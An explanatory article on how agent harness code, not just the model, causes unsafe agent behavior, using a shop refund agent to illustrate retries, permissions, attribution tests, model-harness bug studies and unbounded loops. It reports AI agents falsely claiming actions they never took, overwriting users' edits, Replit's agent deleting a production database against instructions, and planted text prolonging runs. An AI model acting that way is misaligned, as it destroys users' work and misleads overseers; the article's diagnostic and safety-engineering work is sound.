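# Unsafe agent behavior caused by harness code rather than the model

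## What an agent harness does

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps. A large language model proposes the steps and ordinary software carries them out. The *model*, which is the trained part, takes in text, returns text or a request to use a tool, and stops. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the model on its own has no loop and no memory between calls.

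An agent's *harness* is all the software around the model. It calls the model, carries out the model's tool requests, handles errors, shortens the history when it grows too long and ends the run. The harness is ordinary software written by programmers, and many of its decisions never pass through the model. A fault in the harness can make an agent misbehave even if the model hasn't changed.

Many engineers use *scaffold* to mean the same thing as *harness*. A few writers distinguish the two, using *scaffold* for what a programmer assembles beforehand (instructions, tool descriptions) and *harness* for the code that then runs. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) reject this distinction in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* because, in practice, the running harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. An *evaluation harness* is a different kind of program, which sets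 test tasks for an AI system and scores the results. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) traces AI's use of the word to software testing, and ultimately to the straps that tie a horse to a cart.

### The parts of a harness

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent has four tools, `fetch_policy`, `verify_identity`, `process_refund` and `send_confirmation`, which all appear in a sample test in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The sample test accepts refunds of up to 100, and the shop similarly requires an employee to approve any refund above $100.

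Researchers divide the harness into different numbers of parts. De Macedo counts a system as a harness only if it has four: a loop, tools, context management, and at least one control that does not rely on the model following instructions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six parts, and *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven. Gertler and colleagues list eight. The lists differ mostly in how finely they divide the harness. Gertler and colleagues' list is the most useful for studying failures because it separates parts that can fail independently.

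| Part | What it controls | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Order of steps, delegation, stopping | One agent handles the complaint from start to finish |
| Context and memory | What the model receives, and what carries over | Refund policy, customer's messages, tool results so far |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist, and how output becomes action | The four tools |
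| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions | "Verify identity before any refund" |
| Sandboxing | Technical boundaries | Access to the payment provider and the order database only |
| Permission model | What runs automatically, needs approval or is forbidden | Refunds up to $100 run; larger ones wait for an employee |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks and records | A log, and a check of the final message against the payment record |
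| Execution runtime and lifecycle | Retries, time-outs, checkpoints | A 60-second wait for the payment provider |

Sandboxing and permissions are easy to confuse. This sandbox would allow a $5,000 refund because the payment provider is inside its boundary, so only the permission rule blocks it. The instruction to verify identity doesn't guarantee a check either, because it is only text in the model's input and the model may not follow it. Gertler and colleagues point out that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion, which here means a few lines of code that reject `process_refund` until `verify_identity` has succeeded.

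The harness does not include the model's weights and training data, or the environment the agent acts on, which here is the payment provider and the shop's database. The boundary between the harness and the model is a little blurred. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude is trained on particular tool formats and calls those tools more reliably than equivalents a customer has designed. Some tools, such as web search, also run in a second loop on Anthropic's servers, so the shop's programmers may not have written or even seen all of the harness they depend on.

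### One run, step by step

Stripped down, the code that drives the refund agent is about ten lines long:

```
context = build_context(instructions, tools, customer_message)
while within_limits(steps, time, money):
    output = call_model(context)
    request = parse(output)
    if request is None: return output
    if permitted(request): result = run_tool(request)   # output or error
    else: result = "refused: not permitted"
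    context = context + output + result
    if size(context) > threshold: context = compact(context)
return "stopped: limit reached"
```

The harness runs a repeating *agent loop* in which it calls the model, runs the requested tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Production harnesses use the same loop with far more code around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) runs it in six phases.

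The *context* is the text the model receives in one call, including instructions, history and tool results. The customer wrote two sentences, but the model receives much more. Bolin explains that in Codex, the first user message comes after the tool definitions, the general instructions, a description of the sandbox and a note on the working folder, and that each message has a role label showing how much weight the model should give it. For the refund agent, the code picks which refund policy to load and how many of the customer's past orders to include. If it loads last year's policy, the model will probably apply it.

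The harness then calls the model. The code determines which version of the model to use, how long to wait, and what to do if the model's provider returns an error. Often it tries again. A *retry* is another attempt at an operation that failed or appeared to fail, and either the code or the model can start one. When the code starts a retry, the context may contain no sign of it.

In the kettle example, the model's first output is a *tool call*, a structured request that the harness run a function. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which the request has a name, an identifier and an input. The harness extracts these and looks up the function with that name, in this case `verify_identity`. Nothing has happened to anyone's account yet.

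The loop normally ends when the model's output contains no tool call. The model may have finished, but it may also have reached its maximum output length or refused the request. Anthropic's API reports why the model stopped and leaves the application to handle it. The ten lines of pseudocode above have a bug because they ignore this reason, so they would send the customer a reply cut off at the length limit as the final answer.

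Suppose the identity check succeeds and the model requests a $60 refund. The harness checks the request against its rules before running anything. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit for building agents, lists six permission modes. In the default mode, a tool that no rule covers goes to an approval function written by the developer, and the harness denies the call if there isn't one. The `bypassPermissions` mode runs nearly every allowed tool without asking, so the same request can succeed in one mode and fail in another. After a denial, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

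Payments happen inside `run_tool`. A *side effect* is a lasting change that a tool call makes in the world, such as a payment, a sent email or a deleted file. Reading the refund policy has no side effects. Anthropic's kit can run read-only tools at the same time, but it runs tools that change something one after another to avoid conflicts.

The harness also has to handle requests that get no timely answer. If the payment provider does not answer in time, the refund may or may not have gone through. The harness can tell the model that the outcome is unknown, or it can send the request again. Sending it again does no harm if the operation is *idempotent*, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Refunds are not idempotent unless developers make them so, for instance by giving each refund a unique number that the provider will process only once.

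The model's only information about what happened during a tool call is the text that the harness appends to the context. The model receives the tool's description and the returned result, but never the code that runs in between. If a careless programmer turns a time-out into an empty result, the model receives only the empty result and may well write that the refund is on its way. A good harness also saves the *trajectory*, the full record of the run with every model output, tool call and result. Without it, an investigator has little more than the final message and the bank statement.

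Each round makes the context longer, and every model has a maximum context length. When the context passes a threshold, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing the context with a shorter summary so that the session can continue. In early versions of Codex, the user had to run a command to do this, Bolin writes, but the current version does it automatically at a threshold set in its configuration. Anthropic warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. For the refund agent, these could include a request the customer made at the start.

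The harness code then either repeats the loop or stops. If no limit is set, the loop runs until the model produces an output without a tool call. In Anthropic's kit, the caps on rounds and spending both default to "No limit", although the company recommends setting a budget for agents in production. Preventing a runaway loop requires an *effective bound*, which is a limit on steps, time or money that covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on the model's output.

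A bigger shop might divide the work among subagents. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, such as comparing the customer's photos with the product listing. In Anthropic's kit, a subagent starts without the parent's conversation history and returns only its final response to the parent. If the parent's request doesn't mention that the customer has already returned the kettle, the subagent has no earlier messages to learn it from.

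### What counts as unsafe

"Unsafe" here covers four kinds of outcome:

- The agent does something that nobody authorized, or something irreversible that the task did not call for. It pays out $600 with no employee's approval, or it deletes the customer's account in order to close the complaint.
- The agent repeats a side effect, so that the customer gets $60 twice.
- Spending or load runs away. The loop calls the model all night over one kettle, or it sends the payment provider so many requests that other shops' payments fail.
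- The agent reports a success that did not happen. The customer reads that the money is coming, and the payment record is empty.

The harm is mildest when the shop only wastes money, as with a night of pointless model calls. A false confirmation is worse because it leaves a customer waiting for money that nobody has sent.

An agent can complete its task unsafely, as when it settles the customer's complaint but issues the refund twice. If it instead admits that it cannot process the refund and hands the case to an employee, it has failed at the task without causing harm. The agent's final message is therefore poor evidence of whether a run was safe. Anthropic's guide to evals distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent says that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

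### The claim, in a form that can fail

With the same model and the same task, a change in the harness can turn a safe run into an unsafe one.

Guo and colleagues write an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness. The claim that harness code can cause unsafe behavior then means that for some model M and task T, there are two harnesses, H₁ and H₂, such that ⟨M, H₁⟩ completes T safely and ⟨M, H₂⟩ does not. Because model outputs vary from run to run, a tester has to compare the share of unsafe runs over many attempts. The tester fixes the model version and its settings, the task and the starting state of the environment, then changes one thing in H and counts the unsafe runs. If no change to H ever altered the share, the claim would be false. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, likewise treats such a test as measuring the safety of one model, run by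 one harness, in one environment.

Harness code can cause unsafe behavior, but this does not mean that it is usually the cause. Measurements of its influence differ widely. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), changing the harness could alter the success rate of attacks on the same model more than fourfold. In *ShellBench* (2026), the choice of harness accounted for only 4.7% of the variation in safety failures, while the choice of model accounted for 75.5%.

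In the kettle example, a small change to the harness can double the refund. Suppose the payment provider takes 40 seconds to answer. If the harness waits up to 60 seconds, it gets the answer and the customer receives $60. Now suppose a programmer shortens the wait to 30 seconds and adds one automatic retry, which looks reasonable because it should make the agent feel faster. The harness gives up after 30 seconds and sends the request again. Unless the refund is idempotent, the provider carries out both requests and the customer receives $120. The model requested one $60 refund in each case, and its output could be identical in both runs.

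A test in which the payment provider always answers immediately would miss this failure. *Fault injection*, which deliberately introduces errors to see how a system responds, would catch it if the tester thought to delay the provider's reply. Testers run a *model-level evaluation* with no harness or with one fixed test harness, and people report its result as a property of the model. The refund agent's model could pass every such evaluation and the shop would still pay twice, because the 30-second wait exists only in the shop's own code.

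## Deciding whether the harness or the model caused a failure

Investigators usually start by reading the trajectory after an agent misbehaves, but this is an unreliable way to find the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best accuracy at about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark in which a judge reads the record of a failed run and picks the step responsible. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure, and that an investigator has to change the suspected cause, run the agent again from the same point and see whether its behavior changes.

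### Two counterfactual tests

To separate the harness from the model, an investigator can run two experiments:

- The *replay test* keeps the model's recorded outputs and runs them through corrected harness code.
- The *model-swap test* keeps the harness code and runs other models through it.

The harness alone caused a failure if correcting the harness code in the replay test removes the failure but running other models through the original code doesn't. The model alone caused it if switching models removes the failure but correcting the code doesn't. If either change alone removes the failure, it needed both a bad harness and a bad output, so the fault is joint. If neither change removes it, the cause is probably outside the agent, such as a database that lists the wrong price.

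Suppose the shop from the kettle example tries two harnesses and two models. The good harness waits long enough for the payment provider and rejects any refund until `verify_identity` has succeeded. The bad harness has the short wait and automatic retry that doubled the refund earlier, and it relies on the model's instructions for the identity check. The careful model checks identity and refunds the kettle's price. The careless model skips the check in some runs, and in others it refunds $90, the price of a toaster in the same order.

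| Failure | Good harness, careful model | Good harness, careless model | Bad harness, careful model | Bad harness, careless model | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gets the refund twice | No | No | Yes | Yes | Harness |
| Customer gets $90 for a $60 kettle | No | Yes | No | Yes | Model |
| Unverified person gets a refund | No | No | No | Yes | Joint |

The double refund disappears when the recorded request runs through the good harness, but changing the model makes no difference. The $90 refund still happens on replay because both harnesses accept the request, but the careful model never makes that request. Changing either the harness or the model prevents the unverified refund, so an investigator who ran only the replay test or only the model-swap test would blame whichever component that test changed.

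Shah describes the same double counting for two steps in a run that cause a failure only together. Each step looks fully responsible when measured with the other left bad, so the two effects add up to about 2 for a single failure. Shah corrects this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. In the unverified refund, if the bad harness is added first, it contributes 0 and the careless model then contributes 1. In the opposite order, the model contributes 0 and the harness 1, so each gets ½. On a simulated failure that needed two steps, Shah's program assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, against a true total of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases, and the shop can't tell from an even split what to fix.

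The replay test also depends on what counts as corrected code. A programmer could add a line that compares every refund with the price in the order, which would also prevent the $90 refund. But if every possible safeguard counts as a correction, almost any failure becomes a harness fault. The investigator therefore needs to choose a standard beforehand, such as the harness's documentation or the shop's written rules. This shop's rules covered identity but not price checks, so by that standard, adding a price check would not count as a correction.

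A model-swap test usually needs more than one replacement model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four harnesses with four models and analyzed 52,168 runs, including some on additional systems. On 45 software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview outscored MiniMax M3 36% to 31% in the Codex harness, but MiniMax outscored DeepSeek 63% to 32% in the OpenCode harness.

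Some effects appeared only when a particular model ran in a particular harness. Zhang and colleagues measured these as *v*(m,h) − *v*(m) − *v*(h) + *v*, where *v*(m,h) is how often model m in harness h finishes a run normally with a result that can be scored, and the other terms are averages for the model, the harness and the whole set. Kimi K2.7 in Codex completed runs 17.6 percentage points less often than expected from those averages on the repair tasks, and 14.4 points more often on a test of long-context planning. These figures measure completion, not safety, but a safety investigator could also find effects specific to one pairing.

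Anthropic did something close to a model swap in April 2026, after users complained that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the API, which other software uses to call the same models, was unaffected. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models, including an instruction to keep responses short. Engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Swapping between two successive models from one company is a fairly weak test, but the result makes it less likely that a quirk of one model caused the drop.

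### When replay stops being exact

Programmers already use replay to test harness code. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes recording trajectories and replacing the model with a mock that returns fixed outputs, so that tests of the surrounding code give the same result every time.

The replay test is exact only while the corrected code sends the model the same context as the faulty code did. The double refund meets this condition because the harness sends the second request before the model receives anything back. The test is misleading when the harness reports a time-out as an empty result and the model then writes a false confirmation. Corrected code would return "outcome unknown" instead, but the next output in the recording would still be the confirmation that the model wrote after the empty result. The failure would appear to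 survive the correction, so the test would wrongly rule out the harness as the cause.

The recorded model outputs are valid until the first step at which the corrected harness code builds a context that differs from the recorded one. From that step on, the investigator has to call the model again with the context that the corrected code builds.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a test that holds all the earlier steps fixed, edits only the context at the decision being studied, and compares fresh samples from the original and edited versions. If the model promised the money in 40 of 50 samples after an empty result and in 2 of 50 after "outcome unknown", the harness's wording would be a cause of the false promise. Running the whole task again uses more compute and is harder to interpret, since later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. The comparison needs many samples because,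 as Shah notes, hosted models' outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

The experimenter also has to restore the environment the agent was acting in. If $120 has already left the shop's account, a history containing only one payment puts the model in a situation that could not have arisen. In such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend starting from before the event.

A restored state can match the saved one by the usual check and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with no model involved, using 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. All the restored copies passed the check, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which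 calls failed. Comparing the copies with one another would not have exposed the error, because they all agreed. Once the experimenters restored the position, all 24 matched the original run.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They replayed the unchanged code from 71 failed runs, and only 42 matched the originals on printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised the number of matches to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in the text of login tokens, and nearly all of those runs ended with the same database changes. But Liu and Lu point out that a live agent could react to the changed text, which a replay of fixed code can't show.

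### Bugs that need both

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of joint faults. An *agent-reactive bug* appears only when the model produces a particular output and the harness handles it in a way that causes a visible failure. The output need not be a mistake. In one case, a model wrote a commit message (a note describing a code change) that contained backticks, which are allowed there. The harness passed the message through the command line, which treated the text between the backticks as a command and dropped it from the message.

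The researchers collected all 32,373 issues that users had filed by April 2026 on the public trackers of four projects. Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI are coding agents, while LangChain and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents. Keyword filters left 18,161 bug reports, of which 11,288 described steps that reached a call to a model. Another filter kept the 3,037 issues with enough discussion to analyze. Two of the researchers read these and found 255 agent-reactive bugs, or 8.4% of those issues: 82 in Codex, 90 in Gemini-CLI, 47 in LangChain and 36 in CrewAI.

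The most common symptom, with 108 cases, was the silent error, in which the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong. For example, Codex once reported that it had started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. There were also 71 crashes, 34 cases in which a raw error message replaced normal output, 33 retry loops and 9 hangs.

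Chen and colleagues sorted the triggers into eight kinds of model behavior. The last two columns below cover two kinds of repair and omit cases in which developers made neither.

| What the model did | Bugs | Main symptoms | Developers merged a harness fix | Developers blamed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | Silent error (54) | 11 | 22 |
| Gave a tool an unexpected argument | 62 | Crash (19), retry loop (19), raw error (14) | 22 | 5 |
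| Broke the expected message format | 49 | Crash (21), silent error (19) | 18 | 5 |
| Took a valid action the harness could not handle | 23 | Crash (13), hang (5) | 2 | 0 |
| Claimed something untrue about its work | 20 | Silent error (18) | 1 | 5 |
| Returned an empty response | 12 | Raw error (5), crash (4) | 1 | 1 |
| Filled the context with too much text | 11 | Crash (6), silent error (4) | 2 | 1 |
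| Used a tool or argument name that does not exist | 11 | Crash (6), raw error (3) | 5 | 0 |

A model that ignores an instruction can still return fluent, well-formed text, so the harness has no error to detect. This is why most of those cases were silent, although in one a Codex subagent ignored its assignment and tried to start further subagents recursively. Output that breaks one of the harness's technical rules usually has an effect the user can see, which depends on the code.

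The study's best evidence for the harness's influence comes from the 62 unexpected tool arguments:

| Project | Crash | Retry loop | Raw error | Silent error | Hang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini-CLI | 7 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 29 |
| CrewAI | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Codex | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 14 |

The pattern fits how each project handles tool errors. LangChain often lets the error propagate until the program stops. Gemini-CLI often returns it to the model, which tries again and may fail in the same way. CrewAI often passes on the raw message. In one CrewAI case, the model left out the name of the coworker its question was for, and the user received a Python error about a "NoneType" object.

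This is suggestive but not a controlled comparison. The projects differ in their models, users and tasks as well as their code, and there are only 7 cases. A proper test would send the same malformed arguments through all four harnesses, which a mock model could do with few resources.

The sample also excludes closed products such as Claude Code, because all four projects are open source. People report only the failures they notice, so 108 is probably an undercount of silent errors. The discussion filter favors puzzling or contested bugs over those fixed quickly, and its threshold differed between projects. The 8.4% is therefore a share of much-discussed issues and doesn't measure how often agents fail this way in use. Most of the 3,037 reports had only one reader. The researchers also inferred triggers from the reports without running a counterfactual test, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection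 to causal labels based on reading applies here too.

### The dispute over repair

Chen and colleagues also recorded where people wanted each bug fixed. In 168 of the 255 cases, users submitted a code change (a pull request) to the harness or complained about it. In 7 cases they complained about the model alone, and in 80 they took no position. Developers merged a harness fix in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In another 116 they joined the discussion without settling on where the fix belonged, and in 38 they did not take part.

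Users and developers rarely disagreed directly. Users targeted the harness while developers blamed the model in only 19 cases, 10 of which concerned ignored instructions. Most of the gap between the two groups came from indecision or silence. Developers merged a fix for 43 of the 114 issues for which users had submitted code.

The figure of 168 probably overstates how strongly users believed the harness was at fault. Users cannot retrain the model, so the harness is the only part they can fix themselves. The researchers also included LangChain and CrewAI issues only if they had a linked pull request, and these two projects account for 83 of the 255 bugs. A pull request to either framework can only change harness code.

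In Codex issue 5807, a user and an OpenAI developer disagreed about whether to fix a failure in the harness or the model. Codex had overwritten the user's changes to a file without asking. The user proposed that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying the model's edits. The developer replied that the team had tried this, and added, "This needs to be addressed at the model level."

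The user had a good argument, because a version check takes a few lines of ordinary code, works with any model, and provides a guarantee that training cannot. The harness records a fingerprint of the file when the model reads it, checks the fingerprint again before writing, and refuses the edit if the file has changed. A weaker measure has already proved insufficient at Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's harness sends the model a list of the user's edits with an instruction to respect them, according to the reply to a similar complaint in the forum thread *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*. The reply says this is "still a guideline, not a hard rule" for the model, which sometimes overwrites the edits anyway.

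A version check detects a conflict but doesn't resolve it, which supports the developer's position. After the harness refuses an edit, the model can read the new version of the file and still overwrite the user's work, this time with a valid fingerprint. The harness can't forbid all edits to changed files, since the user may want the agent to continue from those changes. The agent may also bypass the editing tool. In another thread, *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user reported that Codex restored files to the previous commit as "clean up", which a check inside the editing tool could miss.

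Models differ in how they handle a user's edits, even in the same harness. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in one simple harness while a simulated user changed the code they were working on. The share of tasks solved fell by 1.3 percentage points for GPT 5.5 and by 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Three of the four models that were also tested with a notice about the edit did slightly worse than without one. However, these edits conflicted with the task, so the right response was often to undo them, whereas Codex should have kept its user's changes. The results therefore don't show that better training would have saved the Codex user's file.

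A version check can stop the editing tool from silently destroying work, and a better model can merge the changes sensibly once the check has stopped the tool. OpenAI's Codex team chose both kinds of repair for a related problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the model sometimes deleted and recreated a file after an edit failed, which could cause trouble if it was interrupted in between. The team planned to train future models not to do this and, in the meantime, to limit risky sequences of edits in the product. Users can also work around the problem, as a reply in the Codex thread suggested, by giving the agent its own branch, a separate copy of the code, and reviewing its changes before merging them.

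### Cause, repair site and responsibility

Much of this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: what caused the failure, where it is easiest to fix, and who is responsible for it. The answers can differ. The model caused the $90 refund, since the failure recurs on replay and disappears with a better model. The easiest fix is still in the harness, where one line of code can compare the refund with the order price. The shop is responsible to its customers and its bank whichever component made the mistake.

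A merged harness fix is therefore weak evidence that the harness caused the bug. In one LangChain case, the model kept putting the label "SQLQuery:" in front of its database queries, and the developers fixed this by making the harness strip the label before running the query. Likewise, the OpenAI developer's statement that the overwriting problem needed a fix in the model was about how to repair it and didn't establish what had caused the loss. Programs such as the one in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* now try to diagnose and repair harness flaws automatically, but a successful repair by one of them is also weak evidence that the harness was the cause.

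A failure that can be fixed without a better model was not necessarily caused by the harness alone. Arthur reviews nine incidents in *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug* and observes that each had such a fix, but this doesn't establish what caused them. One does look like a pure harness fault, because an upgrade to the automation platform n8n produced invalid tool descriptions that the model providers rejected before any model received them. In another, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. Arthur attributes this entirely to the agent's write access, but a model that followed the instructions would have left the database alone even with that access, so by the tests above both the harness and the model were at fault.

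Responsibility depends on law, contracts and who was in a position to prevent the harm. In a case that a British Columbia tribunal considered in 2024, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. According to Arthur, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about $812 in damages and fees. The airline was liable for what its website told the customer, whether the error came from the model or from the code around it.

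## Loops without an effective stopping limit

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an *infinite agentic loop* as a repeating path through an agent's code that keeps making costly calls, or keeps adding to stored data, without an effective bound. "Infinite" means that the code allows the loop to continue indefinitely. In practice, most of these loops probably do stop, because the model eventually produces an output that ends them.

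Suppose the shop from the kettle example adds a second agent to review each draft reply and send poor ones back for another attempt. The reviewer rejects any reply that doesn't quote a receipt number, and one customer has lost the receipt. All night, the first agent keeps rewriting the reply and the reviewer keeps rejecting it.

The reviewer loop has a sensible condition, "repeat until approved", and ends quickly for almost every customer, but whether it ends for this one depends on what two models write. This makes the fault harder to notice than an ordinary infinite loop, which usually has a condition that can never become false, for example because the programmer forgot to increase a counter. That kind of loop fails the same way on every run, so someone normally notices it the first time.

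A hung program waits for something that never arrives, so it uses few resources and changes nothing. An agent in a loop, however, stays busy, so a monitor that only checks for activity will report it as healthy.

Long, legitimate work can be hard to distinguish from a runaway loop. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) analyzed 600 coding-agent runs across two models and two harnesses. The median run took between 60 and 134 model calls, depending on the model and harness, so a hundred steps can be normal. Hou and colleagues' definition avoids this difficulty because it depends on the code, not the length of a run. Under that definition, a loop that finished after three steps still counts if nothing would have stopped it at step 3,000.

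### Exits that are not bounds

An agent loop normally ends when the model produces an output without a tool call, but this doesn't limit how long the loop can run, because the harness can't make the model produce such an output. It also can't make the model follow an instruction such as "give up after three attempts". Text that the agent reads while working can also affect its decision to stop. In *LoopTrap* (2026), planted text made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average.

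Hou and colleagues found a loop without an effective stopping limit in Bisheng, an open-source project. Its code calls a model and repeats the call as long as the response gives a tool request as the reason the model stopped. Each request for a web search adds two messages to the history, which the code then sends back to the model. The code contains a `break` statement, but it exits only the inner loop that goes through the tool requests in a single response, so the outer loop continues.

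A cap on the number of steps is a real bound, but only on the code inside it. Suppose the shop's drafting agent may take at most 20 steps per draft, and the reviewer makes one model call per round. After *n* rounds, the two agents have made at most 21*n* calls:

| Rounds | Most steps in any one draft | Most calls in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 10 | 20 | 210 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,500 |

The drafting agent's counter resets to zero each round, so the agent never exceeds its limit. The total is unbounded because nothing limits *n*.

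Testing on typical customers may not reveal this problem. Rejections are not independent, because the missing receipt makes the probability of approval, *p*, zero in every round for this customer. The shop could test a thousand ordinary complaints without encountering such a case. If the reviewer instead approved each draft with probability *p*, independently of earlier rounds, the expected number of rounds would be 1/*p* and the expected number of calls would be at most 21/*p*. That limit is 42 calls when *p* is 0.5 and 420 when it is 0.05, which the shop could probably tolerate.

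A cap of three rounds would limit every complaint to 63 calls. Alternatively, the harness could count both agents' calls toward a single limit for the whole complaint. Subagents' calls would have to count toward that limit too, or recursive delegation would give each new agent a fresh one. Any feature that restarts a halted agent must not reset the count.

### How the cost grows

A long loop costs more than its number of steps suggests, because the harness sends the whole context again at every step. If the first call sends *C* tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) and each step adds *a* more, then call number *t* sends *C* + (*t* − 1)*a* tokens. Over *T* calls, the total is

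*TC* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2.

When a loop resends its full history at every step, the tokens added by earlier steps are sent again each time, and their total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With a starting context of 5,000 tokens and 500 more added at each step, a 20-step run sends 195,000 input tokens and a 200-step run sends 10.95 million, about 56 times as many. At $3 per million input tokens, the short run costs about $0.59 and the long one $32.85, excluding the charge for output.

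Actual bills are usually lower because of *caching*. The provider stores its processing of the part of the context that hasn't changed since the last call, and typically charges a tenth of the normal price for it. Kumar and Pandey simulated caching on their 600 runs and found that 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache. Ignoring the discount overstated costs about sevenfold on average. In the example above, caching would reduce the cost of the 200-step run to about $3.57 and that of the 20-step run to about $0.10. The long run would still cost about 37 times as much as the short one, with only ten times as many steps.

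The number of model calls explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost across these runs, while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. The link between calls and cost is partly true by definition, since every call costs money. Still, the results suggest that trimming tool output will do little to control cost if the agent keeps taking steps.

The cost per call stops growing when the context is full. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested a harness with compaction turned off, and runs that outgrew the context window ended with an error. A full context therefore limits a loop by accident. Compaction removes this limit so that long legitimate tasks can continue, but it also allows a loop to continue indefinitely.

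### Searching source code for missing limits

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for infinite agentic loops by reading an agent's source code without running it. It works in five stages:

1. It extracts the loops, model calls, tool calls, growing data, exits and limits from the project's Python files. It also translates the constructs of eight agent frameworks into a common form. This matters because a programmer using the LangGraph framework, for example, can declare which step follows which and create a loop without writing `while` or `for`.
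2. It joins these elements into a graph whose arrows show what can run after what.
3. It finds the groups of elements that can all reach one another, since these are the places where execution can return to its starting point. Exits and limits play no part at this stage.
4. For each such cycle, it works out what decides whether another round happens, and then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A disabled limit doesn't count, and nor does a cap on an inner agent call.
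5. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters out the candidates that look harmless.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories. The first four stages produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the filter reduced these to 74 findings. Two of the researchers then checked each finding by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six contained real loops, but each had a limit that IAL-Scan missed, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

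| Type of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retry without a limit | 17 |
| Tool-call loop without a limit | 16 |
| Chat between agents without a limit on turns | 14 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 |
| Loop through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 |

The shop's reviewer loop would belong in the last row. Retries are the largest group, and they can also duplicate actions and overload other services. In one case, a project called LiteRAG keeps asking the model for a plan until the code can parse the answer. The code discards any parsing error without reporting it. If a later check rejects the plan, the code marks the attempt as unsuccessful and asks again.

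One of the tool-call loops is in a virtual assistant that the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint for other developers. Simplified, the code does this:

```
while True:
    result = call_model(messages)
    if result has no tool call and no text:
        messages = messages + "Respond with a real output."
    else:
        return result
```

The programmer was dealing with a real problem, since models sometimes return nothing, as in some of Chen and colleagues' agent-reactive bugs. The code sends the conversation to the model. If the response contains text or a tool call, the function returns it. If the response is empty, the code adds a short demand to the conversation and calls the model again. Each further empty response adds another copy of the demand. The function doesn't count attempts and has no time limit or budget. Capping how often the larger program may call this function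 wouldn't help, because all the repetition happens inside one call.

This loop will rarely run for long if empty responses are random. If 1% of calls come back empty, three in a row should happen about once in a million. The danger is a persistent cause, such as a provider's filter that blocks every answer to a particular question. Even then, the damage is mostly API charges and server load, because the loop calls no tools while the responses are empty. Replacing `while True` with a limit of, say, three attempts and then returning an error would fix it.

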